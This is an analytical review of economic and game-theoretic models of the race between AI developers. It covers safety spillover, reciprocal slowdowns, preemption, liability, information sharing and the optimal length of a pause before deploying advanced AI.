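Spillover can make full safety a better choice than partial safety. Consider the original version, in which carelessness is certain to cause a disaster, with μ at 1, e at 0.5 and a careless rival. If half of a team's safety work reaches the rival without slowing it, full safety has an expected payoff of 0.25. The team is sure to lose, but the rival's AI now avoids disaster half the time. With this spillover, one-third safety, which was the best choice without it, has an expected payoff of only 0.14.

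In Grace's model, which she calls "the complicated race/anti-race", two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The model centres on spillover, so a player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. Its chance of building AGI first is a logistic (S-shaped) function of how much it invests in capabilities relative to the other player. The winner's identity and safety then determine the chances of several futures, from utopia to doom.

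In the example where putting everything into safety turned out best, she assumed the following:

- AGI without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future for a while. A mediocre future is worth 5% as much as utopia, or minus 5% if it is a bad one.
- The player always picks the better kind of mediocre future. The rival has a 5% chance of picking something actively terrible.
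- The player also makes the best use of an AGI that does what its builder wants, while the rival has a 5% chance of ending up with a bad mediocre future even then.
- The rival puts all its effort into capabilities.
- Going from no safety work to nothing but safety work cuts the player's chance of being first from 50% to zero.
- Half of the player's safety work counts towards the rival's safety.

A player that does only safety work is certain to lose, but its work gets the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says that safety gain is worth much more than the lost chance of winning.

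### Rebuilding the example

The essay doesn't give every input, so checking the result takes a few assumptions. Let utopia be worth 1 and doom 0. Suppose that unsafe AGI which causes neither doom nor a lock-in turns out as well as safe AGI would, that half-safe AGI is worth the average of safe and unsafe, and that the rival has its 5% chance of wasting a good outcome whether or not its AGI is safe. The four possible victories are then worth:

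| Who wins | No safety | Full safety |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 0.864 | 1 |
| The rival | 0.818 | 0.948 |

Doing only safety work is better for the player than racing, as Grace found. If the player races, each side wins half the time without safety, for an average value of 0.841. If the player does only safety work, the rival always wins, but with half-safe AGI, which is worth 0.883.

With no spillover, full caution would be worth only 0.818. To match racing, the safety work must raise the value of the rival's victory by about 0.023, out of a possible 0.130, which requires a spillover of about 17.6%. A player choosing between the two extremes should race if the spillover is lower than that and choose full caution if it is higher.

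That figure depends heavily on whether the rival's 5% chance of wasting a good outcome also applies to unsafe AGI that happens to turn out well. Grace mentions it only for safe AGI. If it doesn't apply to unsafe AGI, a win by an unsafe rival is worth 0.863, almost exactly as much as a win by an unsafe player. Racing then gains the player almost nothing, and full safety is better at any spillover above 0.2%.

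How much effort a player should put into safety also depends on how its chance of winning falls as it does so. Suppose the chance falls steeply at first, so that moving a tenth of the effort to safety cuts it from 50% to 27%. On the first set of assumptions, the player should then do no safety work if spillover is below 17.6% and only safety work if it is above. If the chance of winning instead falls in a straight line, the player should put a third of its effort into safety even with no spillover, and all of it once spillover passes about 47%. So with the gentler decline, some safety work is worthwhile without any spillover, but it takes more spillover to justify doing only safety work.

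Spillover also matters more to developers that are behind. For a developer with an even chance of winning and 50% spillover, two-thirds of the protection from its safety work comes through its own AI and one-third through its rival's. If the developer has only a 20% chance of winning, these shares are reversed. A trailing developer that wants to survive has a strong reason to do safety work that others can use.

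### How much it matters who wins

Grace admits that her models "probably aren't very good". She uses them only to argue that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower, because the answer depends on many inputs that could plausibly take different values.

The result in Grace's example depends heavily on one of those inputs, the assumption that a safe victory by the rival is worth about 95% as much as a safe victory by the player. Many people who favour racing would reject that assumption. In the conversation Grace reports, her friends say the other side probably has worse values and might lock them in before thinking them through.

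A stripped-down version of her model shows how much this matters. Let v be the value of a safe victory by the rival, where one's own is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Let q be the chance that AI without safety work causes a catastrophe, and k the spillover. With everything else as in her example, doing only safety work is worth v(1 − q + kq) and racing is worth (1 − q)(1 + v)/2. Safety work is better if

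v > (1 − q) / (1 − q + 2kq).

| Danger without safety work | 25% spillover | 50% spillover | 100% spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 15% | 92% | 85% | 74% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The percentages are the minimum that the rival's safe victory must be worth. If losing is as bad as winning is good and a catastrophe is nine times as bad, that victory's value, v, is 80%. At a 15% risk, giving up the race to work on safety then requires a spillover of about 71%, which seems a lot to hope for. If a catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, v is 98%, and a spillover of 6% is enough at the same risk.

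For a firm that cares only about profit and would go bankrupt if it lost, a rival's victory is no better than a catastrophe. Such a firm should never give up all chance of winning, however much of its safety work the rival would use. But its chief executive would survive a rival's success and might well be better off than after an unsafe victory. Grace's result is therefore much more convincing as advice to the people who run the companies than to the companies themselves.

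In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the blogger niplav (2024) was surprised to get the opposite answer from a model with many uncertain inputs. In the model, an American victory in a race carries an average 10% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 20%. If the United States stays out and shares its safety research, China takes about four years longer and its risk falls to 15%. Racing had an average value of 0.754 and not racing 0.722, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 1 is the average value of a future in which an international project builds the AI.

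The gap is small, and it depends on a guess about how much American restraint and shared research would reduce the Chinese risk. If they cut it to 11% instead of 15%, the two choices would be about equal, and below 11% not racing would be better. niplav's own estimate for an American victory is also about 55%, not the 10% used here. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, or for how much a rival's risk would fall.

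Subsidizing the more careful developer, which some people would prefer to making these comparisons, does not reliably make the race safer when its competitors are nearly as careful. This result comes from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which studies developers that divide their spending between safety and performance.

### Would a rival use the work?

In Grace's model, half of a player's safety work automatically protects the rival, even though the rival spends nothing on safety. That assumption is optimistic, because published research is free to read, but applying it usually takes computing power or testing time, or makes the model refuse some requests. A rival that puts everything into capabilities will adopt safety methods that require almost no sacrifice or that improve its product, and may well ignore the rest.

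Training on human feedback spread quickly because it made chatbots more useful. But DeepSeek's R1 complied with every harmful request in Cisco's test, although methods for training models to refuse had been public for years. Spillover is probably high for work that makes a product more useful and close to zero for safeguards that customers find annoying.

Some evidence suggests that practices spread as well as techniques. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that after a few frontier developers published safety frameworks, 13 more agreed to write their own, and several leading Chinese developers signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but it finds limited evidence that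 these work in the long term, so copying them may not make a developer safer.

Economists usually see spillover as a reason firms do too little research, because the firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this to AI safety and suggests that firms probably do too little exploratory safety work. Grace's argument is compatible with this, though it seems to point the other way. A developer that could die in a catastrophe caused by its rival gains from every safety method the rival adopts. It would gain even more if the rival paid for the method, so it is usually tempted to leave the work to the rival. That temptation disappears when the rival is certain to do no safety work.

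### Would it also speed the rival up?

When safety research also makes AI more capable, publishing it helps the rival go faster. Bucknall and colleagues give training on human feedback as an example. They warn that joint safety work can also expose national secrets or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

In Grace's example, a faster rival doesn't make the player worse off, because the player has already given up all chance of winning and the model doesn't include time. A real developer would lose some of the time it needs to find better safety methods, and if it had chosen a moderate amount of safety, it would also lose some of its chance of winning. It can avoid most of these losses by publishing only work that makes AI safer without making it more capable.

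Governments have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

AI may offer fewer such opportunities. Bucknall and colleagues think the least risky subjects are shared safety protocols and ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. They see more danger in sharing research infrastructure or working together on tests of dangerous capabilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and stick to things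 like risk-management procedures and incident reports. But these probably do less to prevent a loss of control than a working method for controlling AI would, so the safest work to share may also have the smallest benefit.

The economist Gan (2026) concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they published everything immediately, they would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together, which takes 69 months and has a 6% chance of catastrophe.

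This is no reason for a developer to publish its capability research if its rivals do not, since they could use it and keep their own secrets. Gan adds that delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the race, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

### Would a safer rival take more risks?

A rival might use shared safety work and end up no safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets everyone make their AI safer at little cost. Several years later, the systems that companies release are as risky as before, because the companies have used the extra safety to build more powerful AI. Drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts usually lose only part of the safety benefit. Competition between AI companies can eliminate it completely, and in unusual versions of the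 SPT model it leaves everyone in more danger than before.

Gan's scenario suggests a smaller loss. When he makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't react. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements he tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. If a rival's reaction in Grace's example cancelled that much, the spillover needed to make full safety better than racing would rise from 17.6% to about 24–27%.

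A rival that already puts all its effort into capabilities can't do this, because it has no more effort to shift. Modeling Cooperation likewise says that when companies are already building the most powerful AI they can, making their methods safer always reduces the risk. Shared safety work is therefore most valuable against a reckless rival, provided that the rival uses it, which it will do only if adopting it has almost no downside. The most valuable safety research is then probably the kind that produces methods a careless engineer would use anyway because they make the model work better, although this kind is also the most likely to help the rival win.

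## Will the rival slow in return?

Two heads of leading AI companies have suggested they would favor a pause if their rivals paused too. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh 2026). Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

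If both men meant it, each company needs to know whether slowing down would lead the other to slow down too. Two recent models have opposite results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that fear of disaster can make two profit-seeking firms hold back without government help. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan finds that a race already under way continues no matter how bad the disaster would be.

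### Two firms that want to keep earning

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full-speed race) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If neither firm's capability exceeds safety, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm's does, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

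The results depend on three more quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when both advance together.
- λ is the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a race is. The danger grows as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate of disaster that would make the race worth the same to the firms.

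Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β = 1 until disaster strikes. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety, profit grows at only 0.5 but there is no danger. Pacing together therefore costs each firm 0.5 in growth and saves it λ in risk. Both firms prefer it once λ is above 0.5, or in general above

(1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose that a firm slightly ahead of its rival paces while the rival races on. Its profit stops growing altogether, because its own progress adds only as much as the rival's takes away. This costs it 1 in growth instead of 0.5, so slowing down alone pays only if λ is above

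(1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs separate three zones:

- Below 0.5, only racing is stable. Either firm would break a joint slowdown, even if it were certain that the other would keep to it.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, so the firms are in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down even with a rival at full speed behind it.

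The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, the cutoffs are dangers of 5% and 10% a year, for firms whose own progress adds to their profit at a rate of 20% a year. Both cutoffs rise in proportion to that rate, so at 100% a year, which is closer to the pace of the AI boom, they are 25% and 50% a year. Hardly anyone thinks AI is that dangerous, so these faster-growing firms would probably race.

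But the firms in this model can lose only profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the wider losses from a disaster, as a chief executive who expects to die in it probably would.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. With α at 2 and β at 1, they are:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is stable above | Racing is unstable above |
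|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Better safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, though. If the danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, a race can remain stable however close g comes to 1, because the gap then grows only slowly even when firms race, which makes racing less dangerous too.

In the formulas, fiercer competition is a higher β. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the upper one stays at 1. Most of what a firm gains from progress then comes at its rival's expense, so the two firms together gain little from racing that would justify risking a disaster. Fierce rivals therefore have more to gain than mild ones from agreeing to slow down, but they can get stuck in a race just as easily.

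### What happens when the rival catches up

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle zone with a firm that has a small lead. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The leader's capability is 0.2, level with safety, and its rival's is 0.1. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of profit it earns now.

If it paces instead, the rival is moving twice as fast and catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits over that period are worth about 0.150. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and the remaining profits are worth about 0.189. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than it would have had from racing at once. But if the rival slows down when it draws level, the remaining profits are worth about 0.220 and the total is 0.3699. (Fudenberg and Koh give the totals for a rival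 that keeps racing, and the last figure follows from their formulas.)

| Leader's choice | Rival keeps racing | Rival paces once level |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Pace | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |

A leader that slows down loses 1.5% of its value if the rival doesn't respond and gains about 7% if the rival does. On these numbers, the leader should try it if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will slow down once the two are level. The loss is small because the leader can go back to racing as soon as it sees that the rival isn't slowing down.

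A follower can't make the same offer, because its pause wouldn't reduce the danger. The leader has to slow down first and let the follower catch up. A follower that races while the leader slows isn't necessarily refusing a truce, since in the pacing equilibrium the follower races until the firms are level. The leader learns whether the follower will slow in return only after it has caught up.

Once the firms are level, each can keep the other pacing by pacing too and threatening to race forever if the other stops. This threat works in the middle zone because both firms earn more from pacing together than from racing together, and each believes the other would carry it out. But if capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

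Getting rivals to slow in return is harder with more than two firms. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down improves its rivals' chances of winning a commercial prize. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but extra speed may also improve its chances more than before. If the first lab slows only slightly, the others slow in return only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. With a prize three times that value, one of two labs would slow down if the other did. With three labs, the others wouldn't react, and with four they would speed up. If one of three labs slows down a lot, the others slow too, but by less.

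### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan considers the moment when two rivals are both able to deploy AGI and the first to do so wins. Let V be the value of an AGI that stays under control, p the chance that it doesn't, D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the winner's investment. S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. Deploying first is then worth

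(1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I,

and letting the rival deploy is worth

S(1 − p)V − pD.

The expected cost of catastrophe, pD, is in both lines, so it cancels when a party subtracts one from the other. What remains is (1 − 2S)(1 − p)V − I, so deploying first is better if V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)).

This is the preemption threshold, which doesn't depend on D. The survival threshold, (I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p)), rises with D, so a worse catastrophe widens the "suicide region" between the two thresholds, where both sides deploy at an expected loss.

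Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of losing control is 20%, and second place is worth nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1.25. An AGI worth 3 gives these results:

| Size of catastrophe (D) | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −2 | 1.4 | 3.75 |
| 100 | −18.6 | −20 | 1.4 | 26.25 |

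Deploying first is better by 1.4, however bad the catastrophe is. When D is 1, deploying is also worthwhile in its own right. When D is 10 or 100, both sides would be better off if neither deployed, but each still prefers to deploy first.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability, p, still affects the preemption threshold, because a winner that loses control doesn't get the prize. The threshold is 1.25 when p is 20%, 2 when p is 50%, and 10 when p is 90%. So a more likely catastrophe deters deployment somewhat, but much less than its full harm would suggest.

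Tan also assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer people work on safety. If safety research progresses at a rate of 0.5 a year in his formula, for example, the chance of losing control is 37% after two years and 14% after four. Both sides could gain a great deal by waiting the extra two years. But each compares deploying today with letting the rival deploy today, so neither waits.

### Where the disagreement lies

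Both derivations of the basic result are sound, and they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Fudenberg and Koh also conclude that a firm in the middle zone should race if it is certain that its rival will race forever. The cancellation appears in their model too, since a firm that is level or behind faces the same danger whether or not it slows down. They get a different answer because the leader's choice does change the danger and the rival may respond to that choice.

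Tan leaves out the rival's response because he treats the race as already under way, but that alone doesn't justify leaving it out. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms start at full speed, and each can stop only once, for good. The danger ends when both have stopped. The last firm still running causes all the remaining danger, so it stops in its own interest once that danger outweighs the profit from further progress. The other firm can work this out in advance, so it can risk stopping first. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the last firm would stop.

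This works because the last firm to stop gains only some extra profit. In Tan's model, a party that continues after its rival has stopped wins everything. The value of second place therefore seems to matter more than whether the race has started. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. Tan sets the loser's share at about zero because he expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily and politically as well as commercially. If the loser got 30% of the prize in the example above, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to about 3.1. A party with an AGI worth 3 would then prefer to let its rival go first.

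What happens to companies that fall behind is therefore good evidence about which model applies. If they keep their customers, raise money and catch up within a year or so, second place is worth something and Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are closer to the truth. This has mostly happened so far. If a lead of a few months starts to grow until nobody can close it, perhaps because the leader's AI is speeding up the company's research, Tan's assumptions become more plausible. Both could be right at different times, with restraint able to spread for most of the race but not during a short period at the end.

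If a leader slowed down openly, the rival's response would be another test of the two models. In both, the rival may sprint to catch up, but it may then slow down out of self-interest only in Fudenberg and Koh's.

A limited disaster would be harder to interpret. Tan predicts that a "warning shot" would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing what the parties stand to gain or lose. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that it could, if it convinced firms that the danger was above one of the cutoffs. But an accident would probably make a catastrophe seem more likely as well as worse, and a higher probability raises the threshold in Tan's formula too. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also speed up if they thought the danger was low, or if they were stuck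 in the racing equilibrium, so the acceleration doesn't favour either model.

### Making the developer pay, or share the prize

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes two ways of changing them.

The first is a private liability, K, that falls only on the party that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. If second place is worth nothing, the preemption threshold becomes (I + pK) / (1 − p). In the example with a catastrophe of size 10, a liability of 10 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75, which equals the survival threshold, so the suicide region disappears. Tan's target is a liability of 20, which raises the threshold to 6.25, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two sides combined.

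No court could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. This penalty is harsher than the one in his equation, where the developer pays only if it loses control. If a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses its deposit, a deposit of 2 has the same effect in the example as a liability of 10.

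Even that is impossible when the catastrophe is human extinction, so liability is more useful against disasters that people would survive. Tan also concedes that a developer expecting to dominate the world might consider a lost deposit a reasonable price.

His other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give up part of any enormous profits. If the loser's share is large enough, neither side has much reason to go first. The share that closes the suicide region is

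S = pD / (I + 2pD),

which is 40% for a catastrophe of size 10 and 49% for one of size 100. The worse the disaster would be, the closer to an equal split the parties need to come.

If AGI makes its owner as powerful as Tan expects, nobody will be able to force the winner to hand over 40% of the prize. Prize-sharing is more believable between companies under a government that can still tax the winner, but then the race is not entirely winner-takes-all.

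In Gan's scenario, each of the three racing labs normally counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. Full liability would make a lab count all of that danger, while an equal split of the prize would remove the reward for arriving early.

| What changes | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: three labs race | 50% | 75% |
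| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Either change helps a great deal, because the two problems multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it causes is also three times as responsive to the prize. Removing the prize helps more, but that is partly a result of how Gan built the scenario. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the prize sensitive enough to speed to explain it. He also considers a case in which the race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 75%. There the prize accounts for about 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, compared with about 65% in the main case. (Both figures are averages over the two orders in which he could remove the problems.)

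### What rivals should know about each other

It seems natural that rivals who know more about each other would be less afraid and therefore more careful. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where teams trade safety for a better chance of winning. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams that hate losing as much as they hate disaster, with skill moderately important (μ = 2), their formulas give these risks:

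| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

Teams that know nothing choose their precautions for an average race, which in this case is safe enough for them to take full precautions. When teams know everything, they can see when the race is close, and the leader then has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Some leaders learn they are far enough ahead to be completely safe, but this adds no safety, because teams that know nothing were already taking full precautions.

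In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, but full knowledge isn't always the most dangerous case. When carelessness helps a team a lot and the teams don't much mind losing, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if two teams know everything and 78% if each knows only its own capability. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes large risks in case the race is close, but it may give up if it knows it is far behind.

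Real developers have partial information, and they differ in resources and skill. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy, that the longer a breakthrough stays hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see a breakthrough until later. If a model stays hidden for a time L, a firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts.

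Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing remains stable, if α, β, g and the discount rate are as before and the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The last column assumes that a unit of time is two years, so a firm's own progress adds to its profit at 100% a year.

| Effective hazard | Longest delay | If one unit is two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
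| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 15 months |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

When the danger is only just high enough to sustain pacing, a company can undermine it by keeping its progress secret for a few months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by hosting an embedded evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

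These findings are compatible because the rivals learn different things. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. With more information, they learn how close the race is, and close races are dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's firms already know they start level. Each needs to learn whether the other has kept to the agreed speed, and can retaliate if it hasn't. Openness is therefore more likely to help, and less likely to do harm, when rivals have an agreement to protect.

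Better information about whether a rival has stopped can backfire. In part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm fears that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. Quick news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also means that a firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

In one example, a firm thinks there is only about a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is reasonable, but stopping can still be worthwhile because racing forever is so ruinous. The outcome depends on how long news about the rival takes to arrive, measured in units of the average time before a continuing race ends in disaster. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units on average, two reasonable firms can agree to stop at once. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, that agreement breaks down and they race.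 If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, while a large one would help.

Tan expects verification to help early in a race and cause trouble near the end. A leader that sees its rival is years behind can take its time, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that people do behave this way. An evaluator could reduce this danger by confirming only that each company was keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing which was ahead.

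## When to slow, and for how long

If the winner takes everything, a developer that wins by a year gets no more than one that wins by a day. Any lead the winner still has at the end is time it could have spent making its system safer. A leader can therefore decide how much of its lead to use for safety work, and when.

### Seven weeks to spend

Leads are now short. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one capabilities index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for just over three months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the leading closed ones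 by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and safety work during a pause would cut that risk at a rate of 50% a year. The table compares two lengths of pause if nobody else slows down. It uses the earlier assumptions that losing is as bad as winning is good, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, and the developer starts with an even chance of winning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before April 2024. The computing power used for the largest models grows at least fourfold a year.

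| | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a seven-week lead | 29% | Nearly four times the whole lead |
| Progress given up on the index | 0.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Open models when the pause ends | About three and a half months behind | About two months ahead |
| Risk if this developer still wins | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Largest acceptable drop in its chance of winning | 1 percentage point | 10 points |
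| Growth in available computing power meanwhile | 5% | 100% |

The two-week pause is easy to justify because the developer would probably still be ahead afterwards, but it reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point. The six-month pause reduces it by more than four points, but a developer that took it alone would fall behind models that anyone can download, and would almost certainly lose more than ten points of its chance of winning. Even pausing for its whole seven-week lead would reduce the risk only to 13.7%. The lead is worth much more if safety work goes unusually fast while it lasts, or if other developers slow down too.

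Seven weeks may understate the real lead. The figure is for individual models, and a company's leading model is sometimes overtaken by another from the same company. Companies also keep better models in-house for a while before releasing them. Epoch puts the gap between open and closed models at 8 points. At 15 points a year, that is more than six months of progress rather than four.

### Danger that lasts and danger that passes

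How long a pause should last also depends on the kind of risk it is meant to reduce. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In Goff's (2025) definitions, a state risk recurs in every period the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, a powerful model that criminals could steal creates a state risk for as long as it exists. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. The risk from switching on the first superintelligence is mostly of this kind.

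If the danger is a state risk, stopping doesn't end it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can make people safer in the long run, because they spend less time at each dangerous level. It also makes them richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore typically above zero and may be high.

The argument is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't mean that an AI developer should hurry. It does mean that a pause achieves little if the developer leaves a dangerous system running and does nothing to fix it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger also continues during a pause, the leader has to wait until safety catches up. Suppose its capability is ahead of safety by three months of full-speed progress, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The wait is then six months. If the risk of disaster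 starts at 4% a year and stays proportional to the gap, the total risk during the wait is about 1%. Six months of racing would instead double the gap and carry a risk of about 3%, and the danger would continue after that.

The date of a transition does not by itself change its risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged, unless the danger rises faster than the rate of experimenting. Suppose ten dangerous experiments stand between today's AI and superintelligence. If doubling the pace quadruples the danger per year, ten experiments in five years are twice as risky as ten experiments in ten. A five-year pause followed by a five-year sprint would then be riskier than working steadily for ten years. A pause before the transition helps only if people use it to make the transition safer, or go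 through the transition more slowly afterwards.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that waiting makes the launch of AGI safer but leaves people exposed to other deadly risks. They should therefore stop waiting once further delay would raise the chance of a safe launch, in percentage terms, by no more than the chance that something else kills them in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that delay gives asteroids and dangerous inventions other than AI more time to do damage. For a developer in a race, the danger that grows fastest during a pause usually comes from a rival.

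These models mostly leave out rivals. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's paper, cites Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats existential risk policy as a single decision by the whole world. This is a serious weakness when applying the results to competing firms.

### How long people now alive should want to wait

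*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) contains the most detailed calculation of this kind. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their lives on average at any risk of annihilation below 97%.

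In Bostrom's basic model, each year of delay for safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, but people keep dying at 2.5% a year. The table shows some of the optimal delays calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
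| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate speed. If it hardly improves, waiting is pointless, and if it improves very fast, the work is soon done. Valuing later years less than earlier ones usually lengthens the wait. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the 20% column becomes 2.6 years.

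Bostrom's formula gives a delay of a little over two years for a starting risk of 15% if safety work removes half the risk each year, and no delay if it removes a tenth. These figures assume a steady 2.5% chance of dying each year. For someone with a 1% chance, the delay with faster safety progress rises to about three and a half years. Both delays are far longer than a seven-week lead. An executive who accepts the assumptions behind them would therefore want everyone to wait much longer than one company could wait alone without losing its lead, and has a strong reason to seek an agreement.

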